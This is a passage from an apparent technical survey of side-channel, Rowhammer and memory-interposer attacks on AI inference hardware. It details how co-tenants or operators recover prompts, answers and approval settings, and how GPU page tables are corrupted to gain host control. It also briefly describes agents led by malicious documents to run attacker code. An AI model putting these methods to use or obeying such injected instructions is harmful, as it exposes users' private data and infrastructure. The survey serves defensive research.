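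These are the most alarming numbers from any co-tenant experiment, but the setup made the attack easier. The service used the same public instructions for every request and kept their KV cache in the same place in memory, so the attacker could work out in advance which of its own memory locations corresponded to which part of the instructions. Chen and colleagues also built the medical questions from templates, which probably made them more uniform than real patients' messages.

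The attacker also chose each answer token from a list it had built from sample answers for the same task, so the 87.3% is accuracy among expected words rather than across the model's whole vocabulary. A reconstructed answer might still reveal a diagnosis, but the result doesn't show that an attacker could recover an unusual surname or a random password.

Some of these conditions hold in practice. Open-source agent frameworks publish their standard instructions, and many services run public models. Preparation took about 13 to 20 hours of computing per model for the token attack and about an hour for the attribute attack. The spying slowed the victim by 1–3% during prefill and 4–6% during decode, which an operator could easily mistake for ordinary variation.

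Timing can also reveal how an operator has configured an agent. The agent's instructions may tell the model to ask for approval before a consequential action, or to go ahead without asking. An attacker looking for agents to trick would want to know which agents act without asking. *PolicySniff* (Fu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) showed that a co-tenant could identify, with about 94% accuracy, which of two private approval settings was in use.

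The conditions were restrictive. The attacker knew the model, both candidate settings, the exact tasks and the order of the requests. It shared a GPU, or a MIG instance, with the agent and no third customer. The agent handled one request at a time, and the spying roughly tripled its response time, which an operator might notice.

The remedy is to enforce authorisation outside the model. When the researchers moved the approval rule into a separate program, the model received the same instructions under either setting and their classifier did no better than chance. That program had reliable information about each action and whether the user had authorised it. An agent with many tools would have to establish those facts itself, which is harder. Enforcing authorisation outside the model is good practice anyway, because a malicious document can make a model ignore its instructions.

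### One power reading for the whole GPU

MIG divides the memory and compute units, but the GPU still reports a single power figure. In November 2026, Fu, Liu and colleagues used that figure to infer something about a person whose text the attacker had never seen (*Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*).

The target was a newer kind of language model that replaces part of the KV cache with a recurrent state, a fixed-size block of numbers that each new token updates. It was also a mixture-of-experts model, which runs only a few of its sub-networks, called experts, for each token. Private text early in a session changes the recurrent state, which affects which experts run later, even when the later text is public. When the service processes several sessions together, a session that needs different experts from the rest adds work, so the GPU takes longer to finish and its power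 draw drops later.

The researchers ran IBM's Granite-4.0-H-Tiny in one MIG instance of an A100, with sessions built from comments by 60 synthetic authors. An attacker with an ordinary account on the same server read the GPU's power draw and estimated each author's age. The average error was 7.8 years when the team isolated the effect of the recurrent state, and 9.6 years when the service kept its sessions in the usual way. Guessing the median age every time gave an average error of 11.3 years.

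An improvement of 1.7 years is a minor privacy breach. It also took repeated requests, a calibration run and a service that let the attacker continue other people's sessions without seeing the replies, which few services would allow. It matters more in practice that a program without administrator rights, confined to the smallest kind of MIG instance on that server, could read the power draw of the whole GPU.

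Fu, Liu and colleagues describe two more attacks that use such readings. Energon identifies a language model's family and settings from power and temperature, and Veiled Pathways identifies a model in another MIG instance from PCIe traffic. After Energon, NVIDIA recommended turning off these readings for MIG and confidential deployments.

The team also found that private facts survive in the recurrent state after the conversation moves on. After 24 turns about public matters, a classifier that read the state directly recovered a private fact with four possible values 42% of the time, compared with 21% in matched sessions without the fact. To remove a secret, an agent's software therefore has to clear or recompute the state as well as delete the secret from the visible history.

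### Links and host memory between whole GPUs

A customer with a whole GPU doesn't share its cache or schedule with other customers, but may still share a link between GPUs. In *NVBleed* (2025), Zhang and colleagues showed that contention and traffic counters on NVLink reveal what other GPUs are doing, even across virtual machines on Google Cloud. A provider can remove that channel by giving all the linked GPUs to one customer.

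Host memory is harder to separate. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, November 2026) showed that a program on one GPU can learn about a language model on another, even without a link between the GPUs. Both GPUs read and write the server's main memory through the same memory controller.

The signal seems to come from address translation. A component called the IOMMU restricts each device to the memory it may use and translates the addresses the device requests. It looks up unfamiliar addresses in tables that are also in main memory. When the victim's GPU writes to many different pages, the IOMMU performs many lookups, which compete with the attacker's reads and slow them down.

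Several tests support this explanation. At a constant 4 GB per second, writing over a large region of memory slowed the attacker's reads by about 80 nanoseconds, while reusing a small region left them close to normal. Turning address translation off removed the signal, and turning it back on restored it. On a two-processor server, a victim using the same memory controller slowed the reads by 336 nanoseconds, but a victim using the other controller changed them by only 0.3 nanoseconds. The location of the leak looks well established, although Song and colleagues didn't observe the lookups directly, and turning the IOMMU off may change other things too.

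The language-model attack works when the victim's model keeps some of its weights or working data in host memory and writes to that memory steadily while generating. The attacker sees slower reads while the model generates an answer, and estimates the answer's length from how long the slowdown lasts.

When the researchers controlled the answer lengths, the attacker's estimates ranked the answers by length almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99. When the researchers let the model stop on its own, the correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80. Both results exclude runs in which the attacker couldn't tell where one answer ended and the next began. The complete attack worked in six of nine new runs across three larger models.

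Answer length also revealed some refusals. Models often refuse requests briefly, so a short answer suggests that the user asked for something forbidden. With a very small model, the attacker distinguished refusals from answers with a balanced accuracy of 95.5%, where 50% is chance. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the attacker reached 65% and 82% in two runs and failed in a third. The attack also failed on Mistral-7B, which answered most of the forbidden prompts at full length.

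Song and colleagues tried four configurations of vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, with an add-on that moves the KV cache to host memory, and found no measurable leak in any of them. This may be the result that matters most to an ordinary customer. The writes came in short bursts, and in a separate test the team found no leak when the average rate was below about 2 GB per second.

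Confidential customers have reason to care about this channel because NVIDIA gives each of them a whole GPU, which removes most of the other channels. They may be less exposed than the experiment suggests, since confidential GPUs commonly use staging buffers and transfers through a staging buffer produced no signal in these tests. But the tests used ordinary staging buffers on ordinary machines, so the result may not hold for confidential GPUs.

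### Accelerators inside the CPU

An agent may also run small models on the CPU. Recent Intel server processors have a matrix unit called AMX in each core. The processor saves power by shutting the unit down in stages when no program is using it. Kalyanapu, Asher and colleagues found in *GATEBLEED* that an AMX operation takes about 50 clock cycles when the unit is fully powered and up to 20,000 after a long idle period. An attacker on the same core can time one operation to learn how recently another program used the unit.

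This reveals something about the input if the amount of work the model does depends on the input. The researchers built a model with a large and a small expert, and the attacker could tell which one had run. They also trained the model so that sentences from the training data tended to go to the small expert. The attacker could then submit a sentence and guess with 81% accuracy whether the model had trained on it.

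Kalyanapu and colleagues deliberately built the imbalance into the model used for that last result. The training set had only 784 sentences, and they describe the accuracy as an upper bound. They argue that production models can have similar imbalances, but an attacker would get less from a model that spreads its training data evenly.

The researchers report that the channel also works across the boundaries of virtual machines and SGX enclaves. A confidential virtual machine may therefore hide a model's memory from a neighbour while still revealing when the model uses AMX. Intel confirmed the findings, and in June 2024 Lenovo released a firmware update that addresses the deepest sleep stages, where the delays are longest. Another defence is to switch AMX off whenever the core changes programs, but this increases power use by 2–12%. A provider that reserves whole cores for each customer would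 block this version of the attack without changing the processor.

### What defences cost

Giving each customer a whole GPU is the most reliable defence. It removes the shared cache, the shared schedule and the combined power reading, as long as other customers can't read the GPU's monitoring data. But a customer who needs only a seventh of an H100 has to rent all of it and leave the rest idle. For an agent that handles medical records, this may still be cheaper than analysing every possible leak, and confidential GPUs already have to be assigned to one customer each.

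To remove the host-memory channel as well, a provider can place customers on separate memory controllers. This restricts which customers it can place on the same server and may slow some memory accesses. A customer can also avoid the problem by renting the whole server, at a much higher price.

MIG is a reasonable compromise. It stops attacks that depend on tenants taking turns on the accelerator, and Fu, Shao and colleagues saw no sign of the agent's activity when they moved their timing program to a neighbouring instance. It should also stop SparLeak, which needs an undivided cache. But MIG didn't stop the barrier attack or hide the power figure.

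Kim and colleagues suggest that operators who keep time-slicing give every program turns of equal length, whether or not it has work to do, so that the attacker always sees the same delay. The GPU would then sit idle for part of many turns, which defeats some of the purpose of sharing it.

Padding hides a pattern by adding useless work, and the amount of work depends on the pattern. Hiding answer length takes fairly little. A service could generate dummy tokens until each answer reaches a multiple of 64, so answers of 30 to 100 tokens would all become either 64 or 128 tokens long. This adds about 32 tokens on average, or 0.6 seconds at 20 milliseconds per token.

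Memory patterns take more overhead to hide. Song and colleagues defended against the host-memory channel by making the victim use a constant 256 MiB of memory, and the attacker then did no better than chance. A 64 MiB pad left a clear signal. They didn't measure how much the larger pad would slow a real service.

Chen and colleagues tested a defence against SparLeak that replaces 30% of the tokens chosen by sparse attention with random ones. On one model, it reduced the attack's success from about 90% to 73%, but it also lowered a standard measure of answer quality from 0.48 to 0.16.

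In another test, Fu, Shao and colleagues replayed a model's pattern of expert use on a programmable chip. Padding the pattern to a constant level reduced their classifiers' accuracy to near chance but more than doubled the active computing time.

Padding can also fail to hide differences between inputs. If a model does less work for some inputs, the standard defense is to add idle instructions until every input takes equally long. But the AMX matrix unit enters a low-power state during those instructions, so GATEBLEED still distinguishes the inputs by measuring the unit's state.

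Fused kernels combine many small operations into fewer, longer ones, so an attacker sees fewer launches. Developers already fuse kernels for speed, so some of the protection requires no extra work. Fu, Shao and colleagues checked 360 decode steps in a standard version of vLLM with fused expert kernels, and every step launched the same sequence of 216 kernels. This uniform sequence hides which experts ran, at least from an attacker who sees only the launches. It doesn't hide how long decode lasts, and it might make the steps easier to count. Fusing more operations takes a lot of engineering when a program depends on closed libraries.

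Limits on timers seem the weakest of these defences. They would make the attacks noisier, but Kim and colleagues warn that attackers may find another way to measure time. GATEBLEED can stretch a 200-cycle difference to about 10,000 cycles, enough to show up on a deliberately coarse timer. Honest developers also need accurate timers to tune their programs. Blocking other customers' access to power and traffic readings is easier to justify, because few of them need those figures for the whole GPU.

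### How far the laboratory resembles a cloud

The researchers ran the victim workloads themselves, usually on a machine doing little else and with a model they knew. Some experiments also tested harder conditions, which show how much their results depend on a favourable set-up.

| Experiment | Favourable conditions | Harder conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Gu, Levine and colleagues: barriers across MIG | 1.57 kilobits per second with no other customers | 0.77 with two busy neighbours |
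| Kim and colleagues: lengths of turns | F1 score of 94% on a quiet GPU | 50% in the worst case, when background load changed after profiling |
| Chen and colleagues: sparse attention | 91% of attributes and 87% of tokens, with a copy of the victim's model | At most 1.5 points lower without the model, but the attacker had to query the service |
| Song and colleagues: host memory | Correlation of 0.99 with controlled answer lengths | 0.71 to 0.80 with natural lengths; no leak from vLLM with KV-cache offloading |
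| Kalyanapu and colleagues: AMX | 100% right about which expert ran, when the two differed by at least eight layers | 46%, or about chance, when they differed by two |

It is fairly realistic to assume that the attacker knows the model. Many companies run public models with public software, and the barrier attack can help an attacker identify which model a company uses. A model that the company has altered would be harder to profile, although the SparLeak result suggests that an attacker who can use the service may not need a copy of the model.

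Profiling is also realistic as long as the service stays the same, because it takes hours and an attacker can reuse the results. Software updates, a different GPU or new standing instructions could make the profile out of date. Regularly changing an agent's instructions might therefore help against SparLeak, though Chen and colleagues didn't test this defence.

The least realistic assumption in these experiments is that the GPU's other users are mostly inactive. Cloud GPUs often serve many requests together, and other customers come and go. In the time-slicing experiment, constant background load reduced the F1 score only to about 86%, as long as the attacker had profiled the victim under the same load. Most of the drop in F1 came from changes in the load. An attacker can partly adapt by checking how busy the GPU is, and can wait until it is less busy.

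The attacker also has to get onto the same accelerator as the victim. These experiments start with the two already sharing one, so their success rates don't account for the chance that the attacker never gets there. Large public services usually spread requests across many GPUs, which makes it difficult to follow one particular user. A hospital that runs its own agent on a small rented slice of a GPU is easier to target, because all its requests run on the same hardware.

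Agents make these attacks easier in some ways and harder in others. Most of the experiments timed single requests, whereas an agent's many rounds give an attacker more to measure and repeat much of the same context each time. But pauses for tool calls and several subtasks running at once would make the trace harder to divide into separate requests, and a third of the complete attacks on host memory already failed at that step.

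## Experiments that corrupt accelerator memory or firmware

Rowhammer lets an attacker change data they have no permission to write to, whereas the co-tenants described so far only measured their neighbours. Since 2025, researchers have used Rowhammer on NVIDIA GPUs to damage a model's accuracy, then to read other programs' memory, and finally to take over the whole server.

### How repeated reads flip a bit

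GPU memory stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. Reading a cell opens its whole row, which slightly disturbs neighboring rows. If a program opens the same row thousands of times in quick succession, a weak cell nearby can lose enough charge to change its value.

The memory refreshes every row within 32 milliseconds, so an attack has to finish within that time. A built-in defence also monitors for rows that are opened unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. Attackers evade this defence by also opening many decoy rows.

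In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) flipped bits in the GDDR6 memory of an RTX A6000 workstation card. NVIDIA doesn't publish which addresses share a row, so they worked out the layout from timing. GPU memory also responds more slowly than CPU memory and refreshes more often, so they ran many threads in parallel to open rows fast enough.

GPUHammer found only eight bit flips across four memory banks (sections of a memory chip) on an NVIDIA A6000 graphics card, but a single flip can do a lot of damage. In a common 16-bit number format, flipping the highest exponent bit turns a weight of 0.5 into 32,768. The attack used such flips to reduce models' accuracy. NVIDIA responded in July 2025 by recommending error-correcting memory (ECC), which many such cards support but which is off by default.

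### From one flipped bit to all of the GPU's memory

Three attacks published in 2026 corrupt page tables instead of weights. A page table maps each of a program's addresses to a physical block of memory. Programs normally can't write to their page tables, which prevents them from accessing each other's data. But the GPU stores the tables in its own memory, where Rowhammer can corrupt them.

Suppose an entry in the attacker's page table points to block 64, and each block is 2 MB. In binary, 64 is 1000000. If the bit worth 8 flips, the entry points to block 72, which is 16 MB further on. The attacker can now read and write block 72 through an address that used to lead to the attacker's own data.

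A random block isn't very useful, so the attacker first arranges for block 72 to contain another of its own page tables. After a single bit flip, the attacker can write new entries in that table and point them at any block in the GPU's memory without hammering again.

The difficult part is getting a page table onto a weak cell, because NVIDIA's driver normally keeps page tables well away from users' data. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) created enough small memory mappings to fill the usual area, after which the driver placed new tables among the attacker's data. They could tell when this happened because the GPU's memory was almost full, so the driver had to move something out to make room, which caused a measurable delay.

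On their RTX A6000, the team found 34 bit flips in six memory banks, nine of them usable for the attack. Finding a usable flip took about three hours on average, and gaining control of the GPU's memory then took 17 seconds.

The attack recovered 44 secret keys from NVIDIA's cuPQC cryptography library in 1,000 attempts, although each key stayed in GPU memory for only about 0.6 milliseconds. It also extracted weights from a running language-model server. The experiments did not include reading a KV cache, but this should be easier than catching a key because a KV cache can stay in the same memory for a whole agent session.

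The same access lets an attacker alter a model's answers. The team changed one branch instruction in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's matrix arithmetic library, while it was in GPU memory. The accuracy of five image-recognition models fell from 57–80% to about 0.1%, while their running time changed by less than 7%.

A checksum of the weights would not detect this attack, because it leaves the weights intact. The team calls it stealthy for that reason, but an operator who regularly ran a few test inputs with known answers would quickly notice that the model is nearly always wrong. A change that affected only certain answers would be harder to catch, though the team didn't try one.

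### From the GPU to the host

Each page-table entry also has a field that specifies whether the address is in GPU memory or host memory. An attacker who can write entries can change this field and try to read host memory over PCIe. If the IOMMU is on, it restricts this access.

In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues gained read and write access to all of the host's memory in 63 seconds on average. The GeForge attack does much the same by corrupting a page directory, one level above the page table. It caused 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). Both attacks ran with the IOMMU off, which is a common default on Ubuntu Linux.

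GPUBreach works even with the IOMMU on. The Hacker News (2026) reported that it goes through the part of host memory that the IOMMU has to leave open, where NVIDIA's driver receives messages from the GPU. The attacker forges a message whose stated length exceeds the space set aside for it, and the driver copies it without checking the length, overwriting some of its own data. The overwritten data includes addresses that the driver later writes to, so the attacker can change a few bytes anywhere in the operating-system kernel's memory, which is enough to give the attacker's program administrator rights.

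This route also requires the attacker to know where the kernel keeps certain data, which the team assumed another side channel would reveal. The IOMMU is still worth having because it blocks the direct route and leaves the attacker dependent on driver bugs. NVIDIA could fix those bugs by making the driver check what it receives from the GPU, but Lin, Yan and colleagues found dozens of places where it doesn't.

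Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, compared how many flips each attack produced on an RTX A6000:

| Attack | GPUs | Flips per GB on an RTX A6000 | Result | IOMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 | Lower model accuracy | Not relevant, since it doesn't touch host memory |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 758 | Access to all GPU and host memory | Off |
| GeForge | RTX 3060 and A6000 | 18 | Administrator rights on the host | Off |
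| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 | Access to all GPU memory and administrator rights on the host | On |

All these cards use GDDR6 memory, and the attacks assume that ECC is off. Hu and colleagues caused flips on 16 of the 17 A6000s they tested, so the weakness isn't limited to a few bad cards. The rate ranged from 233 to 4,051 flips per GB.

### How GPUThor defeats error correction

ECC on these GPUs stores one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data. This lets the memory repair one flipped bit in a 16-byte block and detect two, but three flipped bits can look like a single error. ECC takes up 6.25% of the memory and can slow programs by up to 10%, so some operators leave it off.

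ECC stopped the earlier attacks because their bit flips were too rare to fall in the same block. GPUThor (published in September 2026) produces far more flips. GDDR6 issues a refresh command about every 1.9 microseconds, which gives roughly 16,800 intervals in the 32 milliseconds between refreshes of a given row. GPUHammer opened the row beside its target once per interval, which was barely enough, since even the weakest cells in GPUThor's tests needed 12,300 to 15,800 openings. GPUThor showed that the built-in defence acts much less often than earlier researchers had assumed. It could therefore open the row 6.6 times per interval, or about 110,000 times before the target's next refresh.

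On an RTX A5000, the result was 94,389 flips in 256 MB of memory, which contains about 16.8 million 16-byte blocks. If the flips fell at random, the expected number of pairs in the same block would be about

94,389² / (2 × 16.8 million) ≈ 265.

The team counted 306 blocks with two flips and two blocks with three flips. The GPUHammer pattern produced 658 flips in the same memory, for which the formula gives 0.013 pairs.

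These counts come from cards with ECC off. The team then turned ECC on in its own A6000 and hammered four banks. The GPU detected 94 errors that it couldn't repair and missed one other. In the missed case, three flipped bits looked like a single error elsewhere in the block, so ECC flipped a fourth bit while trying to repair it. An attacker could use this error to gain administrator rights on the host, even with the IOMMU on.

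Detected errors are also dangerous, because the GPU takes up to 10 milliseconds to stop the program after detecting one, and the attacker needs less than 1 millisecond to change the host's memory through a corrupted page table. But with so little time, the attack worked only with the IOMMU off.

ECC still helps a lot. On the A6000, the complete attack took 1.1 minutes with ECC off, but required about four days of preparation with ECC on. The team assumed the attacker had the GPU to itself during that time. On a shared GPU, other customers' work would probably slow the preparation. An administrator could also notice a sudden rise in corrected errors, although the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand.

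Attacks that only disrupt a service are easier to carry out. The team could crash the A6000 about once an hour, and each crash stopped every program on the GPU until it was reset. An agent would lose its KV cache and have to reprocess the session. Repeated errors also use up the GPU's spare memory rows, and after 18 hours the card qualified for replacement as defective.

### Data-centre GPUs and the vendors' responses

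Lin, Qu and colleagues found no bit flips on four data-centre GPUs: the A30, which uses HBM2, and the A10, L4 and L40. Hu and colleagues found none on eight RTX 6000 cards from the newer Ada generation.

This may only mean that the current patterns don't work on those GPUs. GPUThor tested 1 GB of memory on each of these other cards, and earlier researchers had already caused flips in HBM2 chips. NVIDIA's security notice indicates that GPUs up to the Hopper and Blackwell generations may be affected. HBM3 and GDDR7 correct some errors inside the memory chip, but attackers have defeated similar protection in CPU memory. None of these papers reports a successful attack on an H100 or a Blackwell GPU, so a customer using one has much less reason to worry than someone renting an A5000.

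Cloud providers rent out the vulnerable cards. The GPUThor team used A4000, A4500 and A5000 cards rented from a provider that gave customers no way to turn on ECC. Lin, Yan and colleagues found two providers that offered A4000 or A6000 cards with ECC off by default. A customer whose agent runs on one of these cards should ask the provider to enable ECC and the IOMMU, or choose a different GPU.

The vendors' responses have been fairly limited. After the GPUBreach team reported its findings in November 2025, Google paid a $600 bounty and NVIDIA said it might update its security notice. NVIDIA recommended ECC to the GDDRHammer team. NVIDIA learned of GPUThor on 29 April 2026 and asked the researchers to wait until 25 August, when it planned to publish a new notice. The researchers also informed Google, Microsoft and AWS.

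More lasting fixes would require changes by NVIDIA or the memory manufacturers. The driver could keep page tables permanently apart from users' data, or the GPU could attach an authentication code to each table to detect changed entries. Memory chips could count how often a program opens each row and refresh the neighbouring rows before their bits flip. This fix addresses the cause, but it needs new hardware.

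### Would confidential mode confine the damage?

Lin, Yan and colleagues list the effect of GPUBreach under confidential mode as "Unknown", so for now it can only be inferred from the design.

Confidential mode should keep other tenants from hammering the GPU's memory, because NVIDIA assigns the whole GPU to one virtual machine. The host's administrators can't submit work to the GPU because they don't have the keys. The most likely attacker is therefore a program inside the confidential virtual machine. An agent might start such a program if it followed instructions in a malicious document to run code and its tools had access to the GPU.

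If that program corrupted a page table on an H100, it could probably read everything in the GPU's protected region. All that data belongs to one customer, but the customer may serve many people. At the clinic, for example, a malicious document in one patient's session could expose other patients' records.

Blackwell's memory encryption might make this harder. With some kinds of encryption, one flipped bit in the stored data scrambles a whole block when the GPU decrypts it. The page-table entry would then point somewhere random, and the program would be more likely to crash than to gain access. NVIDIA hasn't published enough about the encryption for outsiders to tell whether it works this way.

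The damage to the host should be smaller in confidential mode, because NVIDIA's driver runs inside the virtual machine. An attack on the driver would take over that machine but not the hypervisor or other customers' machines. The agent's owner would still be at risk, because the virtual machine holds the agent's passwords and unencrypted prompts.

Forging a message to the driver would also be harder, since the GPU blocks programs that have used protected memory from writing outside it. But the operator can try this without Rowhammer, by writing directly to the message queues. The message lengths there are in plain text, and GPUBreach works by falsifying a length. If the driver acts on the length before it checks the message's authentication tag, a malicious operator might be able to use the same bug against a confidential virtual machine. This seems the most important case to test, because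 confidential computing is meant to protect against a malicious operator.

On newer hardware that gives the GPU direct access to the virtual machine's private memory, a corrupted page table might expose that memory too. The attestation report wouldn't reveal a bit flip that happened after startup.

### Compromised firmware

Altered firmware can survive a restart and affect the next customer, whereas a flipped bit in a model's weights or code disappears when the operator reloads the software. Eclypsium warns that this could happen when a provider reassigns a dedicated GPU server. The company has a commercial interest in the warning because it sells monitoring for AI data centres. In December 2025, Eclypsium (2025) also announced that it had joined NVIDIA's programme for startups.

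Eclypsium points to a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC firmware, which runs on the small management computers built into many servers. The flaw, which received the maximum severity score of 10, let anyone who could reach such a computer over the network bypass its login. An intruder might then be able to replace the server's startup software and, through it, the programs that run the model.

The GPU's attestation report doesn't cover the management computer, so the provider has to check that computer's firmware separately before reassigning the server. Attestation of a confidential virtual machine should reveal replaced startup software if it measures every layer. On an ordinary server, the customer gets no such evidence. The customer may still detect a badly altered model by asking test questions with known answers, but can't use them to confirm that nobody is reading the prompts.

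## Experiments with control of the host or physical access to the server

A hostile operator has more power than a co-tenant because it runs the hypervisor. The primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains that even when a virtual machine is confidential, the hypervisor schedules it, handles its input and output, and manages the platform. Each of these tasks lets the operator observe the virtual machine from outside. An operator with physical access to the server can also attach equipment to the memory or hold a probe over a chip.

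### Watching pages, caches and interrupts

Servers manage memory in pages, usually of 4,096 bytes. On Intel TDX, the hypervisor can have a trusted Intel module temporarily block a page, which providers need for tasks such as moving a running virtual machine to another server. When the virtual machine next accesses the blocked page, the processor pauses the machine and identifies the page to the hypervisor. The operator records the page, unblocks it and lets the machine continue. Repeating this gives an ordered list of the pages a program uses, though their contents stay encrypted.

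*TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh et al., IEEE S&P 2026) combined this page trace with cache measurements, which show which 64-byte piece of a page the program touched. The host gets no data when it tries to read a customer's private memory, but the attempt takes a different amount of time if the customer's program has recently used that piece. A variant needs no timer because it uses a special kind of read that fails when the piece is in the cache. The researchers found the leak on all three generations of Intel server processors they tested.

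An operator can also interrupt the virtual machine after every instruction, which gives a much finer trace. Intel has added defences against this twice. *TDXploit* (2025) defeated the second defence by predicting its random behaviour, and stepped through programs with more than 99.99% accuracy. Each step takes about 3.7 milliseconds, so a million instructions would take about an hour, and a customer would probably notice the slowdown. Intel has announced plans for a fix. Page and cache traces seem the more practical threat to a language model.

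### Recovering a prompt from the tokenizer

Before a model can process a prompt, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens and looks up a number for each. The lookup table groups tokens into numbered lists. In an example from Hornetz and colleagues, "Hello" is in list 2,813, after "PAINT". To find it, the tokenizer reads the entry for "PAINT", then the entry for "Hello", and stops. An operator who sees the tokenizer access those two entries and then leave the list knows that the token was "Hello".

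The operator first has to find the tokenizer's table entries in memory. For Llama 3.2, the table had 128,256 tokens spread over 2,175 pages. The researchers sent chosen prompts and watched which pages the tokenizer accessed, which took about 10 seconds per page, or six hours in total. The operator must be able to send prompts to the service but doesn't need the model's weights. The locations stay valid until the program restarts.

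After that preparation, the attacker needs to observe each prompt only once. In a test on 500 questions, with a small language model cleaning up the output, the recovered text was on average 91.5% similar to the original for Llama 3.2 and 94.2% for Gemma 3, and more than half of the questions were recovered perfectly. In another test, on prompts containing invented personal details, the attack recovered complete credit card details from 79.2% of the prompts with Llama and 93.6% with Gemma, without this cleanup.

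The test conditions favoured the attack, since the virtual machine had a single processor core and ran models with one billion parameters. A busy service that tokenizes several prompts at once would produce a messier trace. But a confidential GPU wouldn't help, because the tokenizer normally runs on the CPU. An agent may also tokenize much of the same context in every round, which could let the operator correct errors by comparing traces. The clinic therefore has a good reason to keep the booking password out of the prompt, so that the tokenizer never looks it up.

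The best software defence is a lookup table that produces the same pattern of memory accesses whatever the token. In the team's benchmark, this made lookups 52 to 369 times slower, but they still took only microseconds. At 5 microseconds per token, a 50,000-token session would take an extra quarter of a second, which seems acceptable for a clinic. A monitor inside the virtual machine could also watch for unusual numbers of page faults.

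Hornetz and colleagues notified Intel and several companies that offer private AI services, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, in November 2025. Intel excludes this kind of side channel from its threat model, so it leaves the problem to software developers. The attack's tools are specific to Intel, but AMD takes the same view. Its security notice *TDXRay* (2026) classes the techniques as known and out of scope, and advises developers to avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets, which an ordinary tokenizer makes for every word of the prompt.

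### Recovering text from skipped work

*SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) attacked a model that ran entirely on the CPU inside a TDX virtual machine. The software saved time by skipping neurons (individual units in a layer of the model) that contributed nothing to the current token. In Llama-2-7B, one set of a neuron's weights takes up 8 KB, or two memory pages. The hypervisor can therefore use page faults to identify which neurons the model used.

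Each token produces a pattern of used and skipped neurons. Fifteen neurons can form 2¹⁵ = 32,768 patterns, just enough to distinguish Llama-2's 32,000 tokens. In practice many tokens share a pattern, so the researchers watched up to 100 neurons, ranked the likely next tokens with their own copy of the model, and picked the most likely one that fitted the pattern.

The attack recovered both prompts and answers from five models almost perfectly, with BLEU scores above 0.95. (BLEU measures the overlap between two texts on a scale from 0 to 1.) It slowed the model by only 3.7–7.2%. With fewer neurons monitored, it made some plausible-looking mistakes. In one example it changed "19 April 1984" to "19 April 2001", so an attacker couldn't fully trust a recovered date of birth.

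| | Tokenizer attack | Skipped-neuron attack |
|---|---|---|
| What the operator needs | The model's vocabulary and a way to send prompts | A copy of the base model's weights |
| What the experiment recovered | Prompts | Prompts and answers |
| Accuracy | 91.5–94.2% average similarity | BLEU above 0.95 |
| Effect of running the model entirely on a GPU | None | Stops the attack |

The skipped-neuron attack applies to fewer services. Two of the five models don't naturally leave neurons unused, so Jo and colleagues modified the software to skip the weakest half of their activity. Some services split a model between GPU and CPU, which they simulated by hiding the busiest half of the neurons from the attacker. Three models still leaked everything, while the attack on OPT-6.7B failed almost completely. Private fine-tuning gave little protection. Turning off neuron skipping removes the leak but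 can halve the model's speed.

AMD's confidential virtual machines have had less testing with language models. *SNPeek* (2025) provides tools for measuring side channels on SEV-SNP but applies them to other privacy software. The lack of a published number for AMD is not good evidence of safety, since AMD also leaves page monitoring outside its threat model.

A server gives each virtual machine tables that describe its hardware, and these can contain small programs that the machine's operating system runs. Some operators could use such a program to change private memory as well as read it, in an attack called BadAML. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, the security company Edgeless Systems reproduced the attack on SEV-SNP. Intel's startup firmware can include these tables in the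 attestation report, but that only helps if the verifier has trustworthy values to compare them with.

### Why equal data gives equal ciphertext

Physical attacks on memory exploit the way server processors encrypt it. Intel and AMD use a method that mixes each block of data with a value derived from its address:

C = E(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

P is the data, T the address value, E the cipher and C the ciphertext. The operation ⊕ gives a 1 wherever two strings of bits differ and a 0 elsewhere. The formula contains nothing that changes over time, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext.

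Suppose a toy cipher with two-bit blocks turns 00 into 10, 01 into 11, 10 into 01 and 11 into 00, and an agent's software stores 01 at one address if the user has approved an action and 00 if not. If T for that address is 01, the ciphertext is 11 for "approved" and 10 for "not approved". At another address, where T is 10, the two ciphertexts happen to be swapped.

An observer who sees the ciphertexts 10, 10, 11, 10 at the first address knows that the value changed on the third write. If the observer also knows that the first action lacked approval, they can infer that 10 means "not approved" and 11 means "approved", and can read every later value at that address without the key.

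Real blocks are 16 bytes long, too long for a dictionary of every possible value, so the method works only when a block has a few possible values. Intel's older SGX design for personal computers prevented this attack by mixing in a value that changed with every write, but it could protect only a few hundred megabytes. Server processors have to encrypt up to a terabyte, so Intel gave up this protection.

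### Three attacks with an interposer

An interposer sits between a memory module and its slot, where it can observe or alter the signals. In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues used one to see which addresses a protected program accessed (*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*). Researchers estimated that such equipment cost about $170,000. Three attacks in the autumn of 2025 cost far less and did more than reveal addresses.

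| Attack | Memory | Method | Target | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Active: redirects addresses | Intel SGX and AMD SEV | Under €50 |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Passive: records ciphertext | Intel SGX | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Passive: records ciphertext | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 |

Battering RAM makes two addresses point to the same place in memory, so the attacker can reach protected data through an address that the processor treats as harmless. Intel (2025) acknowledges that this gave the researchers arbitrary read and write access to memory protected by SGX. KU Leuven, where part of the team works, announced that the module used in the attack cost less than 50 euros.

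WireTap records ciphertext without altering it and builds a dictionary like the one above, which was enough to steal the key that a processor uses to prove it is running SGX. The WireTap team told The Hacker News (2025) that their attack mainly breaks confidentiality, while Battering RAM mainly breaks integrity. Both attacks work on older servers with DDR4 memory, so they have limited direct relevance to new confidential GPU servers. TEE.fail showed that newer servers with DDR5 memory can also be attacked.

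### How TEE.fail works

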